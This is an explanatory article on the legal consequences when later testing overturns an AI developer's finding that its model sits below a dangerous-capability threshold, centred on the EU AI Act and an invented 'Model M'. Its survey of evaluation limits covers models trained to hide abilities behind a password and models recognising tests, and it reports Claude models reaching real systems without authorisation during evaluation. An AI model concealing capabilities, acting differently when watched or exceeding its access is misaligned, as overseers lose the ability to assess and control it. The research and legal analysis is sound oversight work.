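# Legal consequences when later testing overturns a below-threshold finding about an AI model

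## How a below-threshold finding is made and how it gets overturned

Some rules on artificial intelligence impose stricter duties on developers whose models have dangerous capabilities, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human help. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which stricter duties or safeguards apply. The developer usually runs the tests that determine whether its model has reached the threshold. A developer that concludes, on the record, that its model has not reached it has made a below-threshold finding. If later testing of the same model shows that this conclusion is false, the finding becomes an overturned finding.

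When a below-threshold finding is overturned, regulators have to decide whether the model now belongs in a stricter category, from what date, and how long the developer has to meet the new duties. They may also have to decide whether the developer deserves protection for testing in good faith or a fine for failing to do so, and whether the model should stay on the market. Courts may hear from people harmed in the meantime. Many of these decisions depend heavily on why the finding was wrong, which in turn depends on how the tests work.

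### Testing for a dangerous ability

A capability test gives a model a set of tasks and records how many it completes. In cybersecurity, the tasks are often "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must exploit a flaw in a practice system to find a hidden string of text, and a program checks the answer. Biology is harder to score. Anthropic tested its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model with trials of how much it helped novices, automated tasks on acquiring pathogens, and a public set of laboratory questions, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims.

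The score depends on how testers run the test as well as on the model. They choose the instructions, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts, and they decide whether to fine-tune it first, which means giving it some extra training on similar tasks. Drawing out a model's full ability in these ways is called elicitation. Two teams with the same model and the same tasks can report very different scores because one put more effort into elicitation.

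Most thresholds are defined in words. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it would meaningfully help a person with basic relevant training create a known threat, compared with what that person could do with the tools of 2021. The definition includes no percentage, so staff have to judge whether a given score on a question set amounts to meaningful help. By December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published safety policies, of which nine used capability thresholds and seven stated an intention to elicit full capabilities in their tests. Magic and xAI had thresholds without the elicitation commitment, and METR also singled them out for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. That combination is weak, because a model may score below a numerical threshold only because testers didn't try hard to elicit its capabilities.

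*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, notes that companies and regulators base major deployment decisions on such assessments. It also warns that results from tests of a model's values can vary widely with simple features of the test's design, and capability tests have the same weakness.

### Why a low score proves little

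Let S(e) be a model's score under elicitation method e, and let T be the threshold. The score that matters for safety is C, the highest S(e) over every method that a capable user could apply. A tester tries a handful of methods and observes B, the best score among them. B cannot exceed C because the tester has tried only some of the possible methods.

If B reaches T, then C reaches it too, and the tester has shown that the ability is present. If B is below T, C may be above or below it. The developer can then conclude that C is below T only by assuming that the untried methods would add at most some margin g, and checking that B + g is still below T. The finding therefore depends on g, which the test does not measure.

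Extra attempts alone can make g large. Suppose a model solves a task one time in ten. A single test attempt will most likely fail, but ten independent attempts will produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. One success is enough for an attacker who can see immediately whether a break-in worked.

High scores can also mislead, because test questions sometimes leak into training data and the model then repeats memorized answers. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found signs of this in many leading models. A suspected leak is easier to address than a suspected untried method, because a tester can write new questions but may not know what other methods to try.

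In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how much an attacker with a small computing budget could improve an AI agent's hacking score. The attacker had the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end graphics processor and no outside help, and could use methods such as repeated attempts, better prompts and training the model on its own successful runs. On InterCode CTF, a public set of fairly easy capture-the-flag puzzles, the score rose by more than 40% relative to the starting point. At that rate, a model that started at 38% would end above 53%. A stronger model on harder tasks might not gain as much, but the budget was tiny compared with the computing any company uses to train a leading model.

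In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Careful prompting was enough on multiple-choice questions, but on code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning worked with the models they had made hardest to unlock. Unlike testers of ordinary models, the researchers knew that the ability was there, and a deliberately hidden ability may behave differently from one that nobody has yet found. The result still counts against any below-threshold finding that rests on prompting alone.

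*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, reports that METR showed in 2024 that differences due to elicitation were much larger than differences between model versions on certain multi-step tasks. The audit concludes that without a description of the elicitation used, a claim about a model's ability is really a claim about one test configuration.

Safety training can also hide what a model is able to do, because a model that refuses dangerous questions will score badly on them whether or not it could answer. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares openly downloadable models with and without their safeguards, using a measure that multiplies how readily a model responds to dangerous questions by its accuracy on harmless questions that stand in for them. In both model families tested, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, the gap between the two versions was wider for larger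 models. A developer that tests only the version with refusals in place may therefore mistake refusal for inability, and the error may be greater for larger models.

The tasks may also miss the ability altogether. Prandi and colleagues used a language model, which they checked against human labels, to sort 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that matter under European rules. They found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, so a lack of concerning results on these public benchmarks is no evidence about those three abilities. The count excludes the specialized tests that developers write themselves, so it gives little information about large companies' internal testing.

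Tests can also saturate, so that a stronger model no longer scores higher. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that this had happened to Anthropic's clearest tests of progress toward automated AI research. Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model that behaves differently when tested can score low even if the tester is careful.

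### Where the law uses the finding

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for models on providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or systemic-risk model for short. A model belongs in this category if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes such capabilities if training used more than 10^25 operations (elementary calculations). Below that figure, the European Commission can still designate a model as a systemic-risk model based on other evidence, so a new test result can change a model's legal category.

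The finding also has a use inside the category. Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following its Code of Practice. Under Measure 4.1, as METR quotes it, signatories define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Every signatory therefore holds at least one below-threshold finding for each of those risks, and later testing could overturn any of these findings.

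California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on the most advanced models, instead bases coverage on size. It defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and it places the heaviest duties on developers of such models with yearly revenue above $500 million. A model below that compute level stays outside the law, however dangerous a later test shows it to be. These large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess capability thresholds. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An overturned finding therefore matters in California as evidence that the developer broke its own framework or misled the public, and it can be fined for those breaches.

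A developer writes the thresholds in its own framework, so it can also rewrite them. The Next Web reported that Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons between February and August 2026. The threshold had covered AI that can "significantly help" people who want such weapons, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic states that its models may give significant uplift to such people but do not meet the new threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) called substitution a reasonable main scenario but worried about looking at that path alone. He also expects companies to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Rewording a threshold can move a model from above it to below it without any new test. This doesn't overturn a finding, but it can leave a later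 tester without a threshold to check one against.

### Careless tests, sound misses and misreporting

A below-threshold finding can be false because the test was careless by the standards of its time. For example, the developer may have given the model one attempt per task when competent testers allowed ten, left out tools that every attacker has, or tested a version that refuses dangerous requests and recorded the refusals as inability. A test is not careless for omitting a method that nobody had yet thought of.

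A sound miss is a test that met those standards but still failed to bring out the ability. Because of the inequality between B and C, this can happen no matter how honest and well funded the tester is.

Misreporting means that the developer published or filed a false or misleading result, perhaps by leaving out the runs that crossed the threshold or by describing a quick check as a thorough one. Misreporting and careless testing can occur together or separately.

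Telling the three apart afterwards depends on records. If the file contains only a score, nobody can tell whether the test was careless or sound, and *Frontier Lag* makes the same point about published research. The standard of the day is also unsettled. Only seven of 12 published policies mention full elicitation, so a developer accused of carelessness can reply that much of the industry promised no more than it did.

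A below-threshold finding is not overturned when someone changes the model and the changed version exceeds the threshold. If a company trains a released model on thousands of worked examples of network attacks, the result may be above the threshold, but the original finding remains true of the original model. Fine-tuning makes this boundary hard to draw, because testers use it to bring out abilities a model already has, while builders use it to add new ones. If a short round of tuning unlocks tasks quite unlike the tuning examples, that suggests the ability was already in the weights, the numbers that are set by training and make up the model. Long training on material that teaches the skill suggests a new model. Cases in between are open to argument, and a developer defending its finding has an incentive to argue that the tuning created a new model.

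In the other kind of case, a safeguard fails while the capability finding stands. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an example. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, received access to OpenAI's model on October 26, 2026, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. It tested the same underlying model with different safeguards switched on and off and found no step change in biological ability. But an early variant without the system-level filters rarely refused requests in a test on evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Fixing the refusals did not change the estimate of what the model could do.

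### Revisions that companies have made

Anthropic publishes periodic reports that rate the risk of catastrophic harm from its models. In August 2026 it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, the risk that a model acts harmfully on its own initiative, from "very low" to "low". Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the incidents, in which Claude models being evaluated without cyber safeguards gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a misconfiguration gave them internet access.

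This revision involves none of the three errors. The incidents concerned how models behave and how testers contained them. Anthropic wrote that its arguments still probably supported "very low" and that it chose "low" to reflect uncertainty. The two ratings also describe different things, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February called the category "Sabotage" and the August assessment centers on newer models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one known as Model 2.

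Another correction in the August report comes closer. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's platforms for human feedback, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. The February report had not accounted for those platforms. Anthropic now rates the chemical and biological risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of the "very low" it had published. The company thus declared its own earlier finding wrong for the same models and the same period. However, it did so because it had missed a gap in the safeguards, and its view of the models' abilities did not change. Omitting platforms with that many users resembles carelessness in assessing the risk around the model rather than in testing its capabilities.

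Outside reviewers can also dispute a finding without running a new test. In its February report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research and development as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". That sentence comes from the updated review, which METR (2026) published alongside the original, and METR expected Anthropic to amend the public report. The review challenged the finding but did not overturn it, since a conclusion without adequate support may still be true. Such reviews are also limited by access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication,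 though it redacted nothing. Reviewers who work only from documents can find a gap in an argument, but they cannot discover that a test score was 20 points too low.

GPT-5's rating moved in the opposite direction. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of the model as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 7, 2025). The company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. That autumn OpenAI lowered the rating, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Employees had kept finding problematic responses after the release.

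That one newspaper report is the only evidence that OpenAI lowered the rating, and The Decoder's summary does not give OpenAI's reasons. If the report is right, OpenAI replaced a cautious above-threshold treatment with a lower rating. No test had overturned a below-threshold finding, because none existed until then. Later testing could overturn the lower rating. The problematic responses might count against it if they showed real help to novices, but they could just as well show only that the filters were unreliable.

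### Model M

None of these revisions is an overturned finding in the strict sense, with one model, one threshold and two conflicting results. An invented case supplies what the public record lacks. Call it Model M, with these facts:

| Feature | Model M |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 8 × 10^24 operations |
| Assumed capability threshold | 50% of a fixed set of cyber tasks |
| Developer's result before release | 38% |
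| Outside team's result, eight months after release | 61%, on the same weights and the same tasks |
| Source of the difference | A fine-tuning method that another developer had published before M's release |
| Developer's yearly turnover | €2 billion |

The 50% line stands in for whatever evidence an authority would accept, and it is more clear-cut than anything in the laws or in most company policies. The developer's score for M was 12 points below the line, so the finding would hold only if better elicitation raised the score by less than about a third. The outside team raised it by 23 points, a 61% increase. Even a 40% increase, which Wei and colleagues got on easier puzzles, would have put M over the line.

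In Europe, M's training compute is below the 10^25 operations that trigger the presumption, so its category depends on evidence of its ability, including the 61% result. That result has no effect in California because M was trained with less than a tenth of the compute that would make it a frontier model under SB 53, although its developer has enough revenue to face the heaviest duties. The Californian rules would apply to a hypothetical larger model with the same test history and more than 10^26 training operations.

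The example is designed to make it hard to say whether the developer was careless. The method was public before the release, and trying it would have cost little compared with training M. But a single publication by a competitor does not make a method standard practice, and the developer may have had no reason to expect such a large gain on this kind of task. An investigator would want to know whether other developers were already using the method in their own tests, and whether M's developer knew of it and decided against it. The developer might also object that the outside team tested a modified model. The 61% counts as a result for M because the team used the tuning as a test method on the released weights, but the objection would be stronger if the tuning data had included close copies of the tasks.

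Whether the developer misreported the result depends on what it said about it, which the table doesn't show. If it published the 38% with its prompts, tools and number of attempts, and stated that it had not fine-tuned the model, its report was true. If it published the same 38% but wrote that it had elicited M's full capabilities, that claim was false.

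## Late designation and the date from which stricter duties apply

Model M's developer recorded a score of 38% before release, and an outside team recorded 61% eight months later. If the higher score puts M among the EU's systemic-risk models, the developer's duties depend on when M entered that category. If M entered it at release, the developer spent eight months in breach of duties it did not know it had. If M enters it only when the European Commission decides so, the developer owed none of those duties before then. The AI Act gives some support to both answers because it has two routes into the category, and the duties start at a different time under each.

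### Entering the category by capability or by decision

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the text of both routes. Under point (a), a model belongs in the category if it has high-impact capabilities, the Act's term for capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Point (a) calls for these to be "evaluated" with suitable technical methods, such as benchmarks. Under point (b), a model belongs in the category if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it.

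Training with more than 10^25 operations triggers the presumption of high-impact capabilities, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate the total before they start the main training run, and those who expect to stay below the threshold should keep monitoring their compute for as long as the model exists. M is 2 × 10^24 operations below the threshold. The Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model, so M's developer would trigger the presumption by continuing to train M with slightly more than a quarter of the compute it has already used.

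A provider whose model is above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by submitting arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not present such risks. The provider has to supply the evidence, which can include benchmark scores or, if training is unfinished, forecasts of them. The Commission then considers whether the arguments manifestly call the presumption into question. It does not accept safeguards as an argument, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider has to keep assessing.

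In Europe, a below-threshold finding has its clearest formal use at this stage. Suppose M's developer had trained a larger model, using 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and that model had the same test history. The developer would have had to notify the Commission, and could have offered the 38% as evidence that the model did not match the most advanced ones. Its duties would have applied while the Commission considered the argument. If the Commission had accepted it, the duties would have ended on the day the developer learned of the decision.

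M itself is below the threshold, so the Commission would have to justify designating it under the criteria in Annex XIII. These are the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark and evaluation results, the model's reach in the EU market and its number of end users. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, a law firm's copy of the annex, sets them out in full.

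The criterion on evaluations is ambiguous for M. It covers the number of tasks a model can do without additional training, and M reached 61% only with additional training. But it also covers how readily a model learns new tasks, and a large gain from a short round of tuning is good evidence of that. The Commission could avoid resolving this ambiguity by relying on the criterion on reach. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A developer with €2 billion in turnover may well have that many, and the Commission could then base much of its case on reach, whether M scores 38% or 61%.

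M's developer may also object that the outside team tested a different model. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that an outsider who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification changes the model significantly. Its rule of thumb for a significant change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for M would be about 2.7 × 10^24 operations. A short tuning run needs far less, so the tuned version wouldn't count as another provider's model, although this doesn't prove that M had the ability before the tuning.

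Once the Commission has designated M, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. A developer that already suspects the tuning data included close copies of the test tasks should therefore raise this before the Commission decides, or challenge the decision in the EU's General Court within the two months the EU treaties allow, rather than save it for the reassessment. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the right to reassessment belongs to providers whose models the Commission has designated under the Annex XIII criteria, and the article contains no matching right for a provider designated after failing to notify.

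### Which date applies to Model M

The case for starting M's duties at release rests first on the word "has" in Article 51(1)(a). A model has a capability whether or not anyone has found it, and M's weights did not change between the two tests. The Commission's guidelines also place a model in the category from the moment it meets either condition. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* adds support, although recitals explain a law's purpose without creating duties of their own. It allows the Commission to designate a model that meets the requirements when this "previously had either not been known" or not been reported by the provider, which implies that a model can meet the requirements before anyone knows. The drafters expected late discoveries, since the European Commission's *Recital 111* page notes that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release.

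On this view, M's developer missed its notification deadline and omitted eight months of required work, including state-of-the-art evaluations, risk mitigation and the tracking of serious incidents. The two-week notification period runs from when the model meets the requirement, or from when it becomes known that it will. There is no separate period for a provider that learns that its model met the requirement long ago, so a developer that discovers its mistake in the eighth month is already about seven and a half months late.

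The argument that the stricter duties start at the decision rests on point (b), under which a model enters the category because the Commission has decided that it does. The Commission states in its guidelines that the duties then begin when the provider learns of the decision. This matches the general rule in the EU treaties that a decision addressed to a particular party takes effect when that party receives notice of it. The Commission also states, in its answers to frequently asked questions, that it doesn't expect providers of models below 10^25 operations to notify it or to meet the safety and security duties unless it has designated their models.

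The guidelines also narrow what a provider has to report. Until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, only crossing the compute line or making a sufficiently large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities triggers a notification. A test score does not trigger one, however high, so M's developer would have breached no duty during the eight months. It would also stay free of the stricter duties while the Commission considered the new result. If that took five months, M would have been on the market for 13 months before the duties began. Whether the developer would then get extra time to comply is a separate question.

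The Commission does backdate duties when a provider fails to notify it as required. The duties then run from the moment the model met the condition in point (a), and the provider may also face a fine under Article 101. If the developer of M had not reported the larger version, with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, its duties would have run from the moment that version crossed the compute threshold, even if the developer sincerely believed that the model was weak.

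The guidelines make the notification duty depend only on compute, which is hard to reconcile with the Act. Article 52(1) requires notification when a model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which is high-impact capability. Compute only creates a presumption of that capability. The Commission's plain-language summary of Article 52, which is not legally binding, also treats the compute threshold and high-impact capabilities as alternatives. The guidelines describe designation under Article 52(1) as a response to a provider's breach, although recital 113 also covers facts that nobody knew. They do not address a provider that was below the compute threshold and honestly unaware of its model's capabilities.

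The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines do not bind providers and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidelines limit the Commission. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about cartel fines, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from enforcement rules it has published without risking a breach of equal treatment or legitimate expectations. M's developer could rely on this ruling to challenge a backdated designation. It would have less protection if a national court had to interpret Article 51 in a dispute between private parties, because the guidelines do not bind that court.

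Backdating would also require a difficult comparison, because the Commission regards high-impact capability as relative to the most advanced models, not as a fixed level. Suppose the best rival scored 58% when M came out, without the tuning method that later raised M to 61%. M's 61% would then appear to exceed the best recorded score, but if the same method lifts the rival to 80%, M was well behind under equal conditions. Newer models might also score 75% without any tuning by the eighth month, so M could have met the condition at release but no longer meet it when the outside team publishes. When a provider contests the presumption, the Commission compares its model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, but a model that nobody reported has no equivalent date.

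The word "evaluated" could support a compromise in which a model enters the category under point (a) only once a suitable evaluation has shown its capability. M's duties would then begin with the outside team's result. The Commission has not adopted this interpretation in its guidelines, and it is strained, since the word more naturally describes how to measure the capability. But it would at least give a developer a date it could know.

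| Start date for Model M | Main support | Position during the eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Release | "Has" in Article 51(1)(a); recital 113 | In breach throughout |
| Outside team's result | "Evaluated" in Article 51(1)(a) | No breach; notification due within two weeks of the result |
| Developer learns of the designation | Article 51(1)(b); the Commission's guidelines and answers | No breach, and no stricter duties until the Commission decides |

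For enforcement by the Commission, the stricter duties most likely apply to M from the date of its designation. The Commission has published this position, and M's developer could hold the Commission to it. But the wording of Article 51 supports the release date more strongly than the guidelines suggest, so a developer could not count on the Court of Justice to agree with the Commission.

### Retroactive and prospective effect

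A legal act is retroactive if it changes the legal consequences of conduct that was already complete, and prospective if it governs only later conduct, even if the product involved is already on sale. The difference matters because courts are suspicious of retroactive burdens.

The leading US test for whether a law applies to past conduct comes from *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf had sued her former employer over sexual harassment. While her appeal was pending, Congress passed a law allowing damages that were unavailable when the harassment took place, and the Supreme Court refused to apply it to her case. A court first checks whether Congress expressly stated what period the law covers. If it did not, the court asks whether applying the law would impair rights a party had when it acted, increase its liability for past conduct, or attach new duties to completed transactions.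 If so, the court presumes that the law does not apply retroactively unless Congress clearly intended it to.

*Landgraf* does not govern the AI Act, but it helps distinguish two possible effects of a designation. An order to evaluate M from now on is prospective, because the developer still supplies the model and can still test it. A ruling that the developer should have been evaluating M since release would increase its liability for past conduct if the duty were new. But if M's capability alone put it in the category, the duty has existed since the Act applied and M had that capability, and the Commission would only be recognizing it. The *Landgraf* test cannot settle M's case, because its result depends on which interpretation of Article 51 is correct.

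The EU principle of legal certainty addresses the problem more directly. In *Racke* (1979), the Court of Justice held that a measure generally cannot take effect before its publication, unless its purpose demands it and the authorities respect the legitimate expectations of those affected. The principle also requires rules to be clear enough for people to know their obligations and act on them. A developer with a score of 38%, a relative standard and no official benchmark had little chance of knowing that it owed the stricter duties.

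Recital 112 of the Act explains that providers can know in advance whether they will cross the compute threshold, because training takes so much planning. This is a good reason for the Commission to backdate duties when a provider ignores that threshold, but to start them later when a hidden ability comes to light. A later start, however, protects a developer who barely tested as well as one who tested thoroughly.

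The related principle of legitimate expectations protects a party that relied on precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authority. A developer's own below-threshold finding is not such an assurance. The Commission's statement that it doesn't expect compliance from undesignated providers below the compute threshold is closer to one, but it is general and the Commission can revise it for the future.

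An accepted rebuttal is stronger because it is a decision about one particular model, but the Commission has made it conditional. The provider must notify the Commission again if the underlying facts change substantially, or if it emerges that the decision rested on "substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information". The Commission may then replace its acceptance with a rejection. According to its FAQ, it can also account for uncertainty in the provider's evidence from the start and set conditions for a later reassessment.

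Suppose the Commission had accepted the larger model's 38%, and the outside team then obtained 61%. The original score was accurate for the method used, but the developer had left out a published tuning method, so the Commission could call its information substantially incomplete. It is less clear when the duties would resume. The Commission writes that after a reversal the model "becomes" a systemic-risk model, which suggests that the duties would start again from the reversal. But its general rule for rejections is that the duties run from the moment the model met the condition, which would include the whole period of the acceptance.

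In *De Compte v Parliament* (1997), the Court of Justice annulled the European Parliament's retroactive withdrawal of a decision recognizing an official's illness as an occupational disease. Parliament had withdrawn the decision because it had misread the law when making it, but the official had been entitled to rely on it, and nothing indicated that he had obtained it with false or incomplete information. By the same reasoning, a developer whose test was sound but gave the wrong result has a good claim that the stricter duties should not apply to the period covered by the acceptance, while a developer that misreported its results has no such claim. A careless developer's claim would depend on how much it told the Commission about its testing.

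### Models released before August 2025

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but under Article 111(3) of the Act, providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. For these older models, the date from which stricter duties apply can therefore be irrelevant.

If M came out on June 1, 2025, the outside team's result arrives on February 1, 2026, when 18 months of the transition remain. The developer has breached nothing, even if M has belonged in the category since release. If M came out on September 1, 2025, there is no transition period, and the developer could be in breach depending on how the dispute over the eight months is resolved. Article 111(3) makes no exception for models that the Commission designates during the transition, so it is not clear that an early designation would shorten it.

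The Commission accepts that the transition may also apply to new releases, because it treats every version that the same provider derives from one main training run as the same model. An outsider may be unable to tell whether it applies, since the answer can depend on unpublished details of the training. If a later test showed that a product launched in 2026 was above the threshold, the provider could reply that the model legally dates from before August 2025.

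### When an agency reverses itself by the wrong procedure

The Commission also has to choose the right procedure, and an American dispute over a knee implant shows the consequences of choosing the wrong one. Menaflex was a collagen implant for repairing the meniscus, the pad of cartilage in the knee. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in December 2008 as "substantially equivalent" to devices already on the market, a route much less demanding than full approval. The agency later reviewed its handling of the case, which had involved pressure from members of Congress, and announced in October 2010 that it should not have cleared the device. It concluded that Menaflex had a different purpose from the surgical meshes it was compared with, because it was meant to stimulate the growth of new tissue. In March 2011 the FDA rescinded the clearance, which moved Menaflex into the strictest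 class of devices and took it off the US market.

The manufacturer, ReGen Biologics, went bankrupt. Ivy Sports Medicine acquired the device and sued. The FDA argued that an agency has inherent power to reconsider its own decisions. Ivy replied that Congress had provided a procedure for moving a device into a stricter class, with public notice and a chance to comment, and that the FDA had bypassed it.

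In *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* (2014), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for Ivy. Judge Kavanaugh wrote that the FDA could not rely on inherent power when Congress had supplied a way to reach the same result. Judge Pillard, dissenting, argued that the reclassification procedure was a poor fit for correcting one mistaken clearance. The FDA lost over its procedure, almost six years after it cleared Menaflex, and the majority did not find that the agency had been wrong about the device.

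No authority has cleared Model M, so the Commission could designate it without undoing any earlier decision. The comparison fits the larger model, whose rebuttal was accepted, much better. Article 52 contains no express power to reverse an acceptance, so the Commission relies on its guidelines and on conditions written into the decision. But the Act does have an express procedure for bringing a model into the category, which is designation under Article 52(4), and the duties then run from the day the provider learns of the designation. A provider could argue, as Ivy did, that the Commission must use that procedure. The Commission would answer that it had said in the acceptance that reversal was possible.

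The Court of Justice can annul an EU act for misuse of powers, which includes acting mainly to evade a procedure that the treaties prescribe. Applying this rule to a procedure in the AI Act would be a modest extension. M's developer could therefore argue misuse of powers if the Commission designated M under Article 52(1), as a model it had not been told about, mainly to obtain an earlier start date. The safer course for the Commission is to use Article 52(4) and accept the later start date. If it is worried about immediate danger, it can also consider restricting the model under Article 93.

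### No official list yet

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission's pages on Articles 51 and 52, which reproduce the law as it stood on July 27, 2026, link to the guidelines but not to any list. One web page claims that the Commission has already designated three models. This is weak evidence, because the page has no named author and cites no decision, and the Commission's pages on the classification rules do not confirm the claim.

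According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on August 29. Some of the requests concerned safety, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Answers about external evaluations could alert the Commission to an overturned finding. An outside team that obtains a result like M's 61% has no official list showing whether the model is already in the category.

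## How long a newly designated provider has to comply

Even if the stricter duties apply to Model M only from the day its developer learns of the designation, the developer cannot meet them all that day. The AI Act gives a newly designated provider no compliance window (the time between entering a stricter category and having to meet its duties). Two other EU laws under which the Commission designates technology companies give them four months and six months to comply.

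### Four months for ChatGPT

The heaviest duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and they start four months after the European Commission notifies a provider of its designation. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026, after OpenAI reported about 159.1 million monthly users of its search function in the EU. According to Search Engine Journal, ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives the compliance deadline as January 2027, while PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives it as the end of December 2026.

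By then OpenAI must have assessed how the service might spread illegal content, harm minors or users' mental health, or disrupt elections, and it must be acting to reduce those risks. It must also undergo yearly independent audits, give approved researchers access to data and keep a public archive of its advertisements. OpenAI has a head start because ChatGPT search already had to meet the DSA's general duties. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that most people do not use ChatGPT mainly as a search engine, and that it is unclear how far the duties extend to the chat function. OpenAI therefore has to settle the scope of its assessment within the compliance period.

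The four months came at the end of a much longer delay. In October 2025, OpenAI announced 120 million monthly EU users, well over twice the threshold. The Commission aimed to finish the procedure in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, but it first had to decide whether a chatbot counted as a search engine. The duties will start about 14 months after OpenAI's announcement.

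OpenAI says it is "preparing to meet the additional compliance requirements", according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*. By early December 2026, no detailed account of those preparations or court challenge had surfaced. If the Commission notified OpenAI on the day of the announcement, the deadline to sue was around November 10, but notices of new cases can take weeks to appear.

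A penalty for missing the deadline can take more than a year. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu on May 31, 2024, and opened proceedings about a month after the compliance deadline. It fined Temu €200 million on May 28, 2026, some 20 months after the duties began.

### Six months for gatekeepers

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how "gatekeepers", the companies that control major routes between businesses and their customers, may treat competitors and users. A gatekeeper has six months to comply after designation. The Commission designated Google in September 2023, and it had to comply fully from March 7, 2024, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026).

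Some technical details were still unsettled after six months. In July 2026 the Commission specified what Google must do for competing search engines and AI assistants. Google must start sharing search data by January 2027 and change its Android operating system by July 2027, according to Cybernews' *Google challenges EU search data order for AI rivals*. Google has challenged both orders and asked the court for interim relief.

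Both laws mostly apply to companies that can anticipate designation by watching their own user numbers rise. In Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, lawyers advise other services with search features to start assessing their risks now rather than in the third month of a four-month window. M's developer had little reason to follow that advice because it believed that M scored 38%, so it has a better claim to extra time than OpenAI or Google had.

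### No window in the AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure against cyberattacks. It sets no later start date for providers new to this category. The time limits in Article 52 for notification and reassessment do not postpone these duties, and the Commission's guidelines add no grace period.

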